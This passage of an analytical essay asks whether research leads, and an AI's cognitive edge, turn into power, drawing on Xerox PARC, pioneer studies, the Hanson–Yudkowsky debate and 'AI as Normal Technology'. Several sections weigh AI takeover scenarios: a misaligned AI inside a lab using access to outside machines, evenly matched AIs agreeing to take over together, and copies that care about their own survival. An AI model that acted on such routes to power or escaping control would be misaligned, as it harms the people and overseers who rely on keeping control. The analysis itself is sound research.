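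Xerox licensed Ethernet to its inventor, Robert Metcalfe, the founder of 3Com, for $1,000. Xerox's managers wanted Digital Equipment, a leading computer maker, to adopt Ethernet so that Xerox's printers and workstations could connect to Digital's machines. The fee looks absurd next to $17 billion, which is more than the roughly $13 billion Xerox itself was worth in June 2000, but the market that made 3Com rich, networks of office PCs, did not exist when Xerox granted the license.

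The valuations also exaggerate what Xerox lost. Investors were paying very high prices for technology shares in 2000, and much of the value of 3Com and Adobe depended on computers and printers that other firms had built. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom doubt that a business like 3Com's would have developed if Ethernet had stayed inside Xerox. Xerox also sometimes kept a share of the gains. It owned more than 30% of Documentum when that company went public, a stake worth about $100 million.

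Across all 35 companies, Chesbrough found that those with more venture capitalists on their boards did better financially, and those with a Xerox insider as chief executive did worse. Companies also tended to do worse the larger Xerox's initial stake was, which he attributes to Xerox's management practices rather than its ownership. His interviews suggested that these practices led spin-offs to look for uses close to Xerox's own business, while outside investors' practices led them to search more broadly. This is plausible, but venture capitalists also try to pick the most promising companies, so some of the difference in performance may have been there from the start.

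### Which causes of failure PARC shows

A shortage of assets like EMI's explains little of this. Xerox had money, factories, salespeople and repair technicians. These suited the laser printer but were much less useful for personal computers, which sold through independent dealers. Weak protection from copying explains more, especially for the graphical interface. It can't explain Ethernet, though, because Xerox held four strong patents on the technology and chose to let others use them.

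Wrong incentives are a better explanation. An open printing standard would have helped rival printer makers, and SynOptics's product made IBM's networks faster, so managers whose job was to sell Xerox equipment had little reason to back either. They also had urgent problems in the copier business. The Federal Trade Commission forced Xerox to license its copier patents, after which Kodak and IBM began to compete for Xerox's biggest customers and Japanese manufacturers began selling cheaper copiers.

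But incentives don't easily explain Metaphor. Its founders had left Xerox, so they had no copier business to protect, yet they still set out to supply the hardware, software and sales force themselves. David Liddle, one of the founders, later said they had no choice because there were no standards to build on. Warnock thought that "Metaphor took the Xerox business model with them". Chesbrough and Rosenbloom lean towards Warnock's view, since Adobe started in much the same conditions. They think that once a company has found a very successful way to make money, its managers judge every new idea by whether it would make money in the same way.

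Something similar happened at Kasper, whose engineers judged Canon's aligner by the standards of an older machine, but Xerox's managers misjudged knowledge from their own laboratory. Xerox's failure therefore came from both wrong incentives and an inability to absorb knowledge. How much each contributed matters for the argument about AI, because better thinking might correct a manager's mistaken idea of what a technology is good for, but it would not change what the company pays him to sell.

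### How often pioneers fail

For a long time, studies of market pioneers found that being first was an advantage. Most of them used PIMS, a database in which businesses described their own history. Pioneers in the database had an average market share of about 29%, and almost half of them were market leaders.

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, distrusted these figures. The database left out companies that no longer existed, and 52% of the businesses in it called themselves pioneers, including competitors in the same market. Golder and Tellis instead used accounts written at the time, drawing on 450 articles and 125 books. To show why this matters, they cite a 1965 magazine that called Howard Johnson's the "most fabulous success story in restaurant chains", a description that a modern reader would assume referred to McDonald's.

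Golder and Tellis defined a market pioneer as the first firm to sell in a new product category, and a failure as a brand no longer sold in that category under its original name. Of the 50 categories they studied, 14 were too old to identify the pioneer with confidence. The remaining 36 included 17 fairly recent consumer products and 12 from a list of brands that had led their markets in 1923 and mostly still did in 1983. They chose the last seven because each had a famous pioneer, which should have biased the results in pioneers' favor. They also tracked "early leaders", the firms with the largest share when a market began to grow quickly.

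| | All 36 pioneers | Pioneers in the seven "famous" categories | Early leaders in the 36 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 29% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 21% | 28% |
| Still leading around 1990 | 11% | 29% | 53% |

Early leaders entered the market an average of 13 years after the pioneers. Golder and Tellis think these leaders did well because they spotted an opportunity and committed large resources to it. In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, the typical pioneer led for only five years, often while sales were still small.

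In their study, Golder and Tellis count Xerox as both a pioneer that failed and a follower that won. Xerox sold the first fax machine in 1964 but lost that market to Sharp. In copiers, they count it as a follower because 3M had been selling its Thermofax copier since 1950. If plain-paper copiers were a separate category, Xerox would be a pioneer that won. Golder and Tellis prefer broad categories because otherwise anyone could call the leader of each small niche its pioneer, and no evidence could ever count against the advantage of being first. That's reasonable, but it means the failure rate depends partly on where they drew the boundaries.

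A research lead is also slightly different from being first to sell. Golder and Tellis separately list the firms that first built a working product. Of these, only Crisco, Coca-Cola and Bell clearly led their categories around 1990, and Bell is one of three inventors they credit with early telephones. PARC isn't on the list, because they name MITS, a small firm, as the first both to build and to sell a personal computer. Laboratories that build something and don't sell it are easy to miss, so even this list may understate how often research leaders lose.

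Most firms in any market don't lead it, so an 11% success rate is less dismal than it sounds. Golder and Tellis examined about 500 brands in 50 categories, or about ten per category. If those ten made up the whole market, a brand picked at random would have a 10% chance of leading it and an average share of 10%. Pioneers did about as well on both measures. The comparison is rough because the brands did not all compete at the same time, but it suggests that being first gave firms little advantage, not that it harmed them.

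Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery had already argued in an influential 1988 review, which Golder and Tellis summarize, that moving first has disadvantages as well as advantages. A pioneer can keep its technological lead and acquire scarce assets before its rivals do. But followers can use its discoveries at lower cost, the technology or customers' needs may change, and the pioneer may be slow to respond. Sometimes that slowness makes sense, because a pioneer that can earn more elsewhere may do best to let its market share shrink while it collects the remaining profits.

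The balance seems to depend on how fast the technology moves. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, which covers 36 product categories, found that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where later entrants could benefit most from newer technology. Similarly, Golder and Tellis found that 67% of pioneers failed in durable goods, such as video recorders, compared with 28% in nondurable goods, such as canned fruit. AI is more like the durable goods in this respect, because its technology moves fast.

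### Why the famous cases mislead

*Appropriability Strategies to Capture Value from Innovation* (Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel, 2016) lists 13 innovations whose originators lost out, including EMI's scanner, the Xerox interface and early search engines such as AltaVista. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel chose these examples to illustrate failure, so the list can't show how common failure is. Every technology on it also went on to succeed for someone else, so the Xerox interface would probably not be there if personal computers had never caught on.

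Suppose 100 laboratories gain a research lead and 20 of them fail to capitalize on it. If half of the failures become well-known stories, but only one in twenty of the successes does, people will hear ten stories of failure and four of success. About 70% of the stories will be about failure, although only 20% of the laboratories failed.

Successes get less attention because they don't seem to need explaining. Thomas Edison is famous for the light bulb, but few people ask why he, rather than another inventor, built a business on it. Gilliam, in *Lessons from history's greatest R&D labs*, says that Edison had to solve more than a hundred technical problems, because his bulb needed a new kind of generator, underground wiring and a power station. He did it in two years, and the venture was profitable by its sixth year. In Teece's terms, Edison lacked most of the complementary assets he needed,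 so he created them. Another example is DuPont, whose central laboratories developed nylon, Lycra and Kevlar. Chesbrough includes it among the large companies that did the most research in their industries and took most of the profits.

Chesbrough thinks this way of working succeeded for most of the twentieth century but broke down towards the end, as researchers began to change jobs more often and venture capitalists funded them to develop ideas their employers had neglected. If he is right, PARC's inventors came along at an unusually bad time for Xerox. Golder and Tellis's figures support this only weakly. Pioneers of postwar categories had smaller market shares than earlier pioneers (7% against 13%), but they failed slightly less often.

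Memory can also make pioneers look more successful than they were. Golder and Tellis found that people tend to remember successful companies as pioneers even when they were not. For instance, many people think Apple pioneered the personal computer, and an earlier study identified Miller Lite as the first light beer, although Trommer's Red Letter came out 14 years before it. Surveys of surviving companies therefore overstate pioneers' success, whereas famous anecdotes understate it. Golder and Tellis avoided much of both biases, but they studied only well-established categories, which leaves out pioneers whose markets never took off.

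Lepore also criticized Christensen's choice of cases. Christensen counted every disk-drive maker, not just the losers, but he chose the industry, and disk drives may be unusual. Whether a firm counts as a failure can also depend on when the researcher stops watching, since some firms, like Seagate, later recover.

### How strong the first premise is

The claim that research leaders often fail to capitalize is well supported if capitalizing means leading the market, but the evidence is much weaker if it means making a profit. Even in the seven categories with famous pioneers, five of the firms that were first to sell no longer led. However, Golder and Tellis measured market share, and acknowledge that a pioneer may have earned a good return before leaving its market. One product can also pay for a laboratory whose other inventions make money for competitors, as the laser printer may have done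 for PARC.

Somebody usually did capitalize eventually. More than half of the early leaders were still leading around 1990, some of them a century after entering. Frictions seem to have affected who led these markets more than whether anyone did. For AI, this is a reason to doubt that the research leader will finish ahead, but a weaker reason to expect that nobody will.

None of these studies measured power. An average share of 28% is far from control, and even a near-monopoly has limits. Xerox once had the plain-paper copier market to itself, but it still had to license its patents after the Federal Trade Commission took action. Commercial failure also doesn't show that a research leader could not have gained power by other means. The Star failed partly because it cost too much and did not work with other companies' products, but those problems would matter much less to someone who wasn't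 trying to sell anything.

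## The case that a cognitive edge does not become control

Xerox needed customers to buy the Star, but UberTool, Robin Hanson's imaginary company, would hardly need customers until the end because it would keep its best tools to itself and use them to make better ones. Hanson still doubted that it had any real chance of succeeding, so his argument does not depend on the difficulty of selling products.

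### Thousands of small insights

Tools often help to improve other tools. Hanson observed that such bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly, and that at most three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He knew of small teams that had suddenly gained great power, but of none that had done so by improving its own tools.

Douglas Engelbart's team looked like a good candidate to be the first, but Hanson thought it lacked the thousands of small insights that usually come from a large community of users. Hanson developed the idea in a list of factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest, using the example of several firms working on the next lawnmower or cell phone. One factor is "lumpy design". Quality varies much more between firms when it depends on a few crucial choices than when it depends on many small ones.

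Suppose a perfect product scores 100 points and every firm has an even chance of getting each choice right. With four choices worth 25 points each, one firm in sixteen gets them all right and scores 100, twice the average. With 10,000 choices worth a hundredth of a point each, the average is still 50, but only about one firm in forty scores above 51, so no firm gets far ahead through luck or a single brilliant idea.

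But this assumes that all the firms are equally good at choosing. A firm that got 80% of the 10,000 choices right would score about 80, far ahead of the others, and a cognitive edge might give a firm that kind of advantage. Hanson's argument therefore works only if the small insights come mostly from use, where thinking harder doesn't help much. That seems right for Engelbart's tools, since nobody in 1968 could have worked out by thought alone what millions of office workers would find confusing.

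Several other factors on the list concern how much competitors learn from and depend on one another. The gap narrows when information leaks, because rivals copy the best design, and shared standards make the leaked information easier to use. If firms need inputs from one another, the winner's suppliers gain too. The gap widens if earlier wins make later ones easier, or if a firm can seize and defend a valuable resource for much less than it is worth. Hanson used these factors to explain why our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, while farming and industry produced far less lopsided results. He thought the main reason for the difference was that information had come to leak much more easily.

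UberTool's secrecy would stop rivals from copying its tools, but it would cut the company off from the users whose small insights it needs. EMI had to sell its scanners to learn from hospitals, which exposed them to copying by rivals such as GE, one of its first buyers.

Yudkowsky agreed that every factor on the list matters. He and Hanson disagreed mainly about how strong each would be for AI, which the list doesn't settle.

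### Dreams of autarky

During the debate Hanson also reposted parts of a 1999 essay, "Dreams of Autarky". He thought people who write about the future expect far too much autarky, or self-sufficiency. Humans evolved in small tribes that made almost everything they needed, and he suspected we still imagine our descendants living that way. For example, many people picture space colonies that supply nearly all their own materials and energy. It would be easier to build self-sufficient colonies under the sea or in Antarctica, but hardly anyone wants to.

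Hanson put in the same category the idea that one small group could suddenly outgrow the world. For that to happen, the group would have to be able to keep advancing its field by itself, without advances in other fields, and progress in that one field would have to be enough to take over everything else. He doubted both, because innovations in each part of the economy depend on innovations elsewhere. He accepted that small isolated groups were becoming more capable, but groups that traded with everyone else were too, and they were still far ahead.

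Hanson argued that more automation would not necessarily change this, since different groups could each automate one part of production and ship the results to one another. Yudkowsky offered computers as a counterexample. An ordinary computer does most of its work on its own processors, even though specialized hardware could do many jobs faster and sending data costs very little. He suggested that a fully automated factory might likewise make most things on site. Hanson replied that computing and manufacturing were probably both well adapted to present conditions, and he doubted that anyone knew which way those conditions would change.

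The essay's forecast for software now looks wrong. Hanson expected software to become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to make a single module that could pass for a human in conversation. Instead, developers built general-purpose models that converse well and also write code and do mathematics. He was more accurate about physical inputs, since the models run on chips whose makers rely on suppliers in many countries.

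In his next post, Hanson accepted that a small group could gain a large advantage from brain emulations, which are software copies of human brains that could do human work. If one group made the final breakthrough when running an emulation already cost far less than a human wage, it could gain enormous wealth. If it also believed it was in a total war, it might turn that wealth into an overwhelming military advantage. But the transition could also go fairly smoothly, with emulations gradually replacing human workers as computers got cheaper, and Hanson was uncertain how large the disruption would be. He argued that it would be far better for firms to seek profits and come to depend on one another than to treat the technology as a war. Much therefore depends on whether the decisive breakthrough comes suddenly and to one group alone.

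### Power that comes from other people

The writer David Chapman disputes a claim that people who fear an AI takeover often start from, that humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent. He argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that made people much more powerful began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently because culture changed, not because brains improved. He thinks the same is almost certainly true of the huge increase in human power since the Industrial Revolution.

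Katja Grace compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an American of average intelligence, who can buy drinks from across the ocean. The American's advantage comes from other people's discoveries and from institutions that let strangers work together. Grace argues that someone today who was twice as clever as anybody else could buy more of the technology that everyone else can buy, but would not have technology twice as good.

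She concludes from this that we should not expect an AI somewhat smarter than a person to outdo a weapons program like the Manhattan Project by itself. That project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. The AI might not even keep what it did produce, because most people who do intellectual work sell it, and an AI's owner would probably collect the money.

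The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes a similar argument about politics in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He writes that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived, and if it means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people clearly don't have the most of it. He argues that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Donald Trump, for example, is powerful because he heads a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate.

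Patel's example from the history of invention is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. But Britain had many people like Trevithick, and they helped it build a global empire. This makes the example less reassuring about AI, because a society with a large enough lead in invention gained power over others even though Trevithick did not capitalize on his own work. Patel also expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", which would shift a great deal of power even if no single AI outwitted humanity.

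Needing other people's help also creates friction. Adam Elkus's *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023) borrows that term from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who used it for the real-world difficulties that upset a plan. Elkus's main example is the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which Vladimir Putin planned in secret with a few loyal advisers. Informants, spies and officers passed up the reports that their superiors wanted to hear. An AI that worked through human helpers would also depend on their reports, and some helpers would lie to it. People already game automated systems, as Uber and Lyft drivers did when they colluded to trigger surge prices.

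Elkus does not think this refutes the possibility of a takeover. Putin had an army but no great cognitive edge, so we can't infer from his failure in Ukraine how well a much better judge of people would have seen through the reports. His failure does show how badly someone can misjudge a situation when nobody around them will contradict them.

The argument from culture is strongest when applied to a single AI slightly smarter than a person, and Grace accepts that it is weaker for a large number of them. An AI can read much of what humanity has written down, and she guesses that AIs would be better than people at using that knowledge and at coordinating with each other. She thinks AIs with the combined abilities of a million present-day civilizations probably could take over. Even so, much of people's power in a society comes from being permitted to do things, and an AI that nobody employs,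 pays or listens to would lack that permission.

### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest recent statement of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They count electricity as a "normal" technology too, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

Their reason is that an invention affects society only after it has passed through several stages, each with its own delays. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, divides the process like this:

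| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers all pursue the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Capable systems are not yet reliable |
| Early diffusion | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and worry about safety |
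| Later diffusion | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators | Organizations, laws and norms have to change |

AI has passed the bar exam, for example, but legal work differs from answering exam questions, so a law firm needs a product that fits that work and doesn't invent cases. The firm may then have to reorganize, as factories did when they adopted electricity. Narayanan adds that AI has already learned most of what it can from the internet and now needs to learn by doing, so slow adoption also slows invention. This is similar to Hanson's explanation of why Engelbart's tools fell short.

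Narayanan's most striking case is radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, and Narayanan says this doesn't seem to be because radiologists still beat AI at any identified skill. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

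Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that talk of "superintelligence" confuses capability, what a system can do, with power, how far it can change the world around it. People who fear losing control expect greater capability to bring greater power, and greater power to bring loss of control if the system has the wrong goals. Alignment researchers try to prevent the last step by making sure that even a very powerful system has the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would prevent the step before it by keeping capable systems from becoming powerful. For instance, a bank might let an AI prepare payments but require a person to send them. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarizes the future they foresee as a division of labor in which control stays mainly with people and organizations.

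In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They write that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems", so an AI could not escape them by improving its own design. This is why they doubt that recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence. In a footnote, though, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

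As the words "and should be" indicate, the argument is partly a forecast that external limits will hold and partly advice to keep them in place. An owner who can make more money by letting an AI send the payments has a reason to ignore that advice. The limits an owner places on an AI also don't restrict the owner. If the people who run an AI company wanted to take over, they could give their own system whatever permissions they liked, and only other people and institutions could stop them. The proposal therefore addresses a misaligned AI much more directly than it addresses a human takeover.

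Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will be much better than people at some of the skills a takeover would require. They predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Computers can easily beat people at chess because chess rewards enormous amounts of calculation. Forecasting, they think, has a simpler structure, and skilled teams already get nearly everything they can out of the available data. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, objected that there is no reason evolution would have made people as good at forecasting as anything could be. They replied that they had never considered human ability fixed by biology, since people get better as their tools improve, and AI is one of those tools.

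"AI as Normal Technology" expected AI to far outperform people at only a few tasks, such as chess, and not to do much better than trained people at forecasting or persuasion. Mathematics has since joined the first group, but a system can be far better than people at proving theorems without being much better at predicting what a government will do. If the paper is right about forecasting and persuasion, an AI's cognitive edge would be smallest in the skills it would most need to take control. The paper gives a reason to expect this, but little evidence so far.

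### What slow adoption can and can't tell us

Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about diffusion are easier to check. Narayanan's slides estimate that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They put the resulting gain in labor productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, a quarter of the share of hours. Even if AI made its users much faster, the effect on the whole economy would be small while they used it for so few hours.

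More recent figures show wider but still uneven use. Census Bureau data reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) suggest that a quarter of American businesses use AI and that use at work is rising gradually. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

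The profit figure is the most favorable to Narayanan and Kapoor but also the hardest to interpret. If every firm in an industry can buy the same AI, competition may force them to pass most of the savings on to customers, as Teece would expect. AI could then do a lot of useful work without raising profits. Gallup's figures are better evidence that adoption is slow, because they measure use directly. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will diffuse slowly once it exists. Present-day surveys can't settle the question, because future systems may need less help from their users.

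The bigger problem with applying these figures to takeover is that they all describe customers. A law firm that adopts AI has to retrain its staff, check the AI's work and consider who is liable for mistakes, but an AI trying to break into a computer network has to do none of this. A laboratory can also use a new model for its own research without waiting for law firms to adopt it.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they say that slow diffusion supports their argument about jobs, but that attackers don't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. They instead assess misuse by whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and by how well society can withstand and recover from attacks. They are fairly hopeful about software, because defenders have used automated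 tools to find flaws for years and know their own systems better than attackers do, but they still think schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. For biological weapons, they point to the materials, equipment and hands-on skill an attacker would need.

In their earlier guide, they also treat the economic and safety arguments as largely separate, and say that a reader could consistently accept one and reject the other. So a reader convinced by the adoption figures still needs another reason to believe that people can keep control of a very capable AI. The figures would probably look much the same if a laboratory were about to lose control of a system it had never released.

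Slow adoption could still make a takeover harder. An AI company needs money for computers and staff, and much of it comes from customers. A misaligned AI would also have fewer systems to exploit if few businesses had put AI in charge of their payments, machinery or networks. But it would not need access to the average business. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms already use AI, and their software runs in many businesses that don't use AI.

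## The case that the frictions belong to human organizations

Before a hospital can use software that warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, it has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff. Narayanan and Kapoor see the slow spread of such tools as evidence that AI diffuses slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. The AI Futures Project replies that doctors have taken up ChatGPT themselves, mostly bypassing their hospitals, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions. It concedes that AI faces more obstacles in factories, where somebody has to build robots and refit the equipment. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, concludes that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology.

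The same reasoning may apply to failed research leads. EMI, Kasper and Xerox were staffed by people, who take years to train, know only part of what their colleagues know, and have their own careers to think about. If those traits caused the failures, an AI might not fail in the same way.

### Why better tools did not make better inventors

When Hanson suggested that Engelbart had been a good candidate for taking over the world, Yudkowsky's first reaction was "With a mouse?" He took the idea more seriously after reading Engelbart's plans for tools that would make people better at thinking, including the people who designed the tools. In "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", he argued that this could not work because the tools helped only with the visible part of thinking.

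His example is writing. Engelbart was right that cutting and pasting on a screen would be better than retyping. But suppose he expected writers to get 20% more done, and overestimated by a factor of ten how much of their effort goes into the mechanics of typing. The real gain would be 2%. Most of the effort goes into finding good sentences and arguments, hidden mental work that a word processor can't help with. Inventing better computer tools also depends mostly on this kind of work, so Engelbart's tools did little to speed up the invention of their successors.

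Yudkowsky compared Engelbart's tools to an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. A compiler that processes its own code may become 50% faster, but it is no better at finding further improvements, so the process stops after one round. Even a few more rounds would not have been enough for Engelbart. If a 50% boost to a team's productivity leads to a further 10% and then 1%, the team ends up about 67% more productive (1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01), which is too little to compete with an outside world that has a thousand times as many brains.

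Yudkowsky also thought that Engelbart had imagined users as clever as himself. He contrasted this with the Windows Vista shutdown menu, on which 43 people at Microsoft had a say over more than a year. They produced a couple of hundred lines of code and an unimpressive menu. Their computers were far better than Engelbart's but had not made them as clever as he was.

Hanson found it hard to believe that modern tools had made office workers only slightly more productive, even at creating better tools. Neither of them had measured it, and the factor of ten is only an illustration. But their explanations imply different things for AI. If Engelbart's team mainly lacked the small insights that a large community of users produces, as Hanson thought, an AI working alone would lack them too. If the team mainly lacked a way to improve the minds doing the work, an AI that could redesign itself would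 have what Engelbart needed. We can't tell from Engelbart's failure which of them is right, because his team lacked both.

### Doing everything in-house

Engelbart's team also depended on outsiders for its chips and electricity, and could not make either better or cheaper. Yudkowsky argued that a group can compound only the improvements it makes itself. If it creates 1% of the progress it uses, becoming 50% better at its own work speeds up its overall progress by just 0.5%. If it created 90%, the same improvement would speed it up by 45%. Keeping trade secrets makes little difference to a group that creates only 1%, because nearly all its progress still comes from outside, where its rivals can get it too.

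The next day, in "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky considered a group that needs almost nothing from outside. He used the example of nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, because he thought it was a simpler case than AI. A nanotech factory could make its own spare parts and solar cells, and could also build more factories.

He asked what would happen if somebody sent a modern computer back to 1950, with modern software but no record of later history or science. He guessed that nobody who received it, not even the Soviet Union, could use it to take over the world. The computer would be far better than any other on Earth, but making a second one would take chip factories that did not exist.

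A nanofactory sent back with a library of designs, including fusion generators and "surveillance bacteria", would be much more dangerous because it could copy itself. Its owner might be able to take over the world. If the owner failed, it would be because they were slow to develop new designs and use the existing ones, not because they lacked factories. Yudkowsky then added an upload, or brain emulation, which would run at enormous speed and could also do the design work. In that case, he wrote, the world might end "in five minutes or so".

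Self-sufficiency also makes small leads more important. A battery that performs 50% better in the laboratory usually comes to nothing, because it is too expensive or too hard to manufacture. But if every country could rebuild its weapons at once, a defense minister who heard about such a battery might have five minutes to work out how the balance of power had changed. A short lead would matter even more for fast minds, since uploads running at 10,000 times human speed would experience 50 minutes as nearly a year.

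Yudkowsky did not think nanotechnology would necessarily lead to a takeover. He imagined a hundred groups racing to build self-copying machines, one of which finishes a week before the rest. He cited a calculation by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas that some such machines could spread across the Earth in two days. But the winner would still need to design weapons or some other means of governing. The ability to self-copy might also develop gradually. A machine that makes 99% of its own parts may still need an expensive chip from an outside supplier, and by the time it can make the chip, other countries may be close behind, and they would still have their nuclear missiles.

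He thought progress might be gradual mainly because design and debugging would remain hard even if manufacturing became easy. He had noticed that Eric Drexler's otherwise cautious book *Nanosystems* assumed that a broken component would fail visibly, immediately and without side effects, which is rarely true of real faults. People control every bit in a computer, yet it takes millions of programmers to make the bits do what we want. This is a large concession to Hanson, because engineers discover many faults only when they or their customers use the product. An AI could do much of the thinking involved in debugging, but it might still have to build the product and wait for faults to appear.

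Yudkowsky expected steeper jumps for AI, partly because he thought that different projects' AIs would be too unlike one another to share improvements. That reason has not held up well, since most leading developers now use versions of the same basic design, the transformer, and a technique that improves one model often improves others. Another of his arguments doesn't depend on it. Even if AIs traded every improvement, which would protect them from one another, nobody could install those improvements in human brains, so a group of evenly matched AIs might reach a compromise among themselves and take over together.

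An AI laboratory today is somewhere between the computer and the nanofactory. It can use its own models for a growing part of its research, but it buys its chips and electricity from others. A misaligned AI inside the laboratory wouldn't own the computers it ran on. But it would have a large advantage over the computer sent to 1950, because the world already contains millions of machines that can run software like it. It could gain a great deal from access to those machines before it had to manufacture anything.

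### A firm staffed by copies

Patel applies a similar idea to companies in *What fully automated firms will look like*, which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He assumes that AI can do nearly anything a person can, and asks what a company would be like if all its workers and managers were AIs. He thinks people pay too much attention to how clever each AI will be and too little to what many AIs could do together because they are software. He is only 25% sure the picture is roughly right.

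His main claims correspond to different causes of failure:

| Claimed advantage | Cause it addresses | A cause it does not touch |
|---|---|---|
| The firm can copy trained workers | Missing assets, if the firm lacks skilled people | Weak protection from copying |
| The firm can merge what the copies learn | Inability to take knowledge in | Missing assets |
| The chief executive can take in the whole firm | Wrong incentives among managers | Weak protection from copying |

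Each human expert takes years to train. A firm could train an AI once and then copy it, along with the tacit knowledge that human experts struggle to pass on. Patel imagines Google with a million copies of its best engineers. A firm could also copy whole teams whose members already work well together. Copying would have helped EMI, which had far too few people to sell and service its scanners. Copies could have taken orders and taught hospital staff to use the machines. But without hands they could not have replaced broken parts, and customers would still have waited for EMI's factories to catch up.

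Merging means that the copies pool what each has learned. Bostrom describes a version of this in a passage from *Superintelligence* quoted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. A billion copies of a program could synchronize their databases every hour, so that each would know everything any of them had learned. Bostrom adds that this works only if the copies store knowledge in a standard format, which the first brain emulations would not. Merging would help a firm like EMI, whose London engineers and American staff worked on different scanners, but the copies would still need somewhere to build the scanner.

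The chief executive in Patel's essay is an AI version of Google's Sundar Pichai. The real Pichai relies on summaries and filtered reports because nobody could follow the work of 200,000 employees. The AI version could follow all of it, and its copies could replace Google's 30,000 middle managers. Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for this role, since a single good strategic decision can be worth billions. Patel thinks such a firm would have no employees who put their own interests ahead of the company's. At Xerox, the head of the printing division could not see how an open standard would make money, and a chief executive who understood the whole company might have overruled him.

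But this would not have saved Seagate, whose managers believed they were serving the company's interests when they cancelled the 3.5-inch drive. An AI that cared only about Seagate's profits might have made the same choice with more confidence. Patel's idea of copying whole firms offers a partial remedy. Seagate could have made a copy of itself to sell small drives to new customers, much as its former employees did when they helped build Conner Peripherals. But if the copy succeeded, it would still take some sales from the original, and the same shareholders would own both.

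None of the advantages in the table protects an invention from copying. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes one that might. It considers groups of brain emulations whose members would let themselves be deleted for the group's sake. The group could save a copy in a trusted state, use duplicates of it for short jobs, and delete each duplicate before its values had time to drift. Such a group could keep its inventions without help from the courts, because no member would leave to sell them. Xerox's researchers did leave, and founded companies like 3Com and Adobe. But loyal staff at EMI would not have stopped GE from buying a scanner and working out how to build its own. A firm made of software also has a new weakness, because a thief who copies the right files gets its workforce as well as its inventions.

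Shulman's argument also shows that identical copies won't necessarily cooperate. Two copies of a selfish person would each want to be the one that survives. Bostrom therefore defines a "copy clan" as a group of identical or nearly identical programs that share a common goal. Whether an AI's copies would form such a group depends on whether the AI cares about some result in the world or about its own continued existence.

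### Copies make the same mistakes

If a firm asks ten copies of one engineer for an opinion, it may learn little more than it would from asking one. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured this with small language models that bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. They estimated how many independent forecasters a group of copies is worth:

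effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always the same. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.7, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A million copies would be equivalent to hardly any more, because the formula's result cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ. In the experiment, groups of 40 did no better than groups of 5, and neither did better than a single model working alone. Combining two companies' models made ten agents equivalent to about 2.3 independent forecasters.

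The questions came from a test of popular misconceptions, which probably made the models' errors more alike than usual. But larger models also tend to make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about real events, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Any group of forecasters would show some correlation, since an event that nobody could foresee makes everyone wrong in the same direction. More worryingly for Patel's firm, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate models are, the more similar their mistakes, so better AI may not solve the problem.

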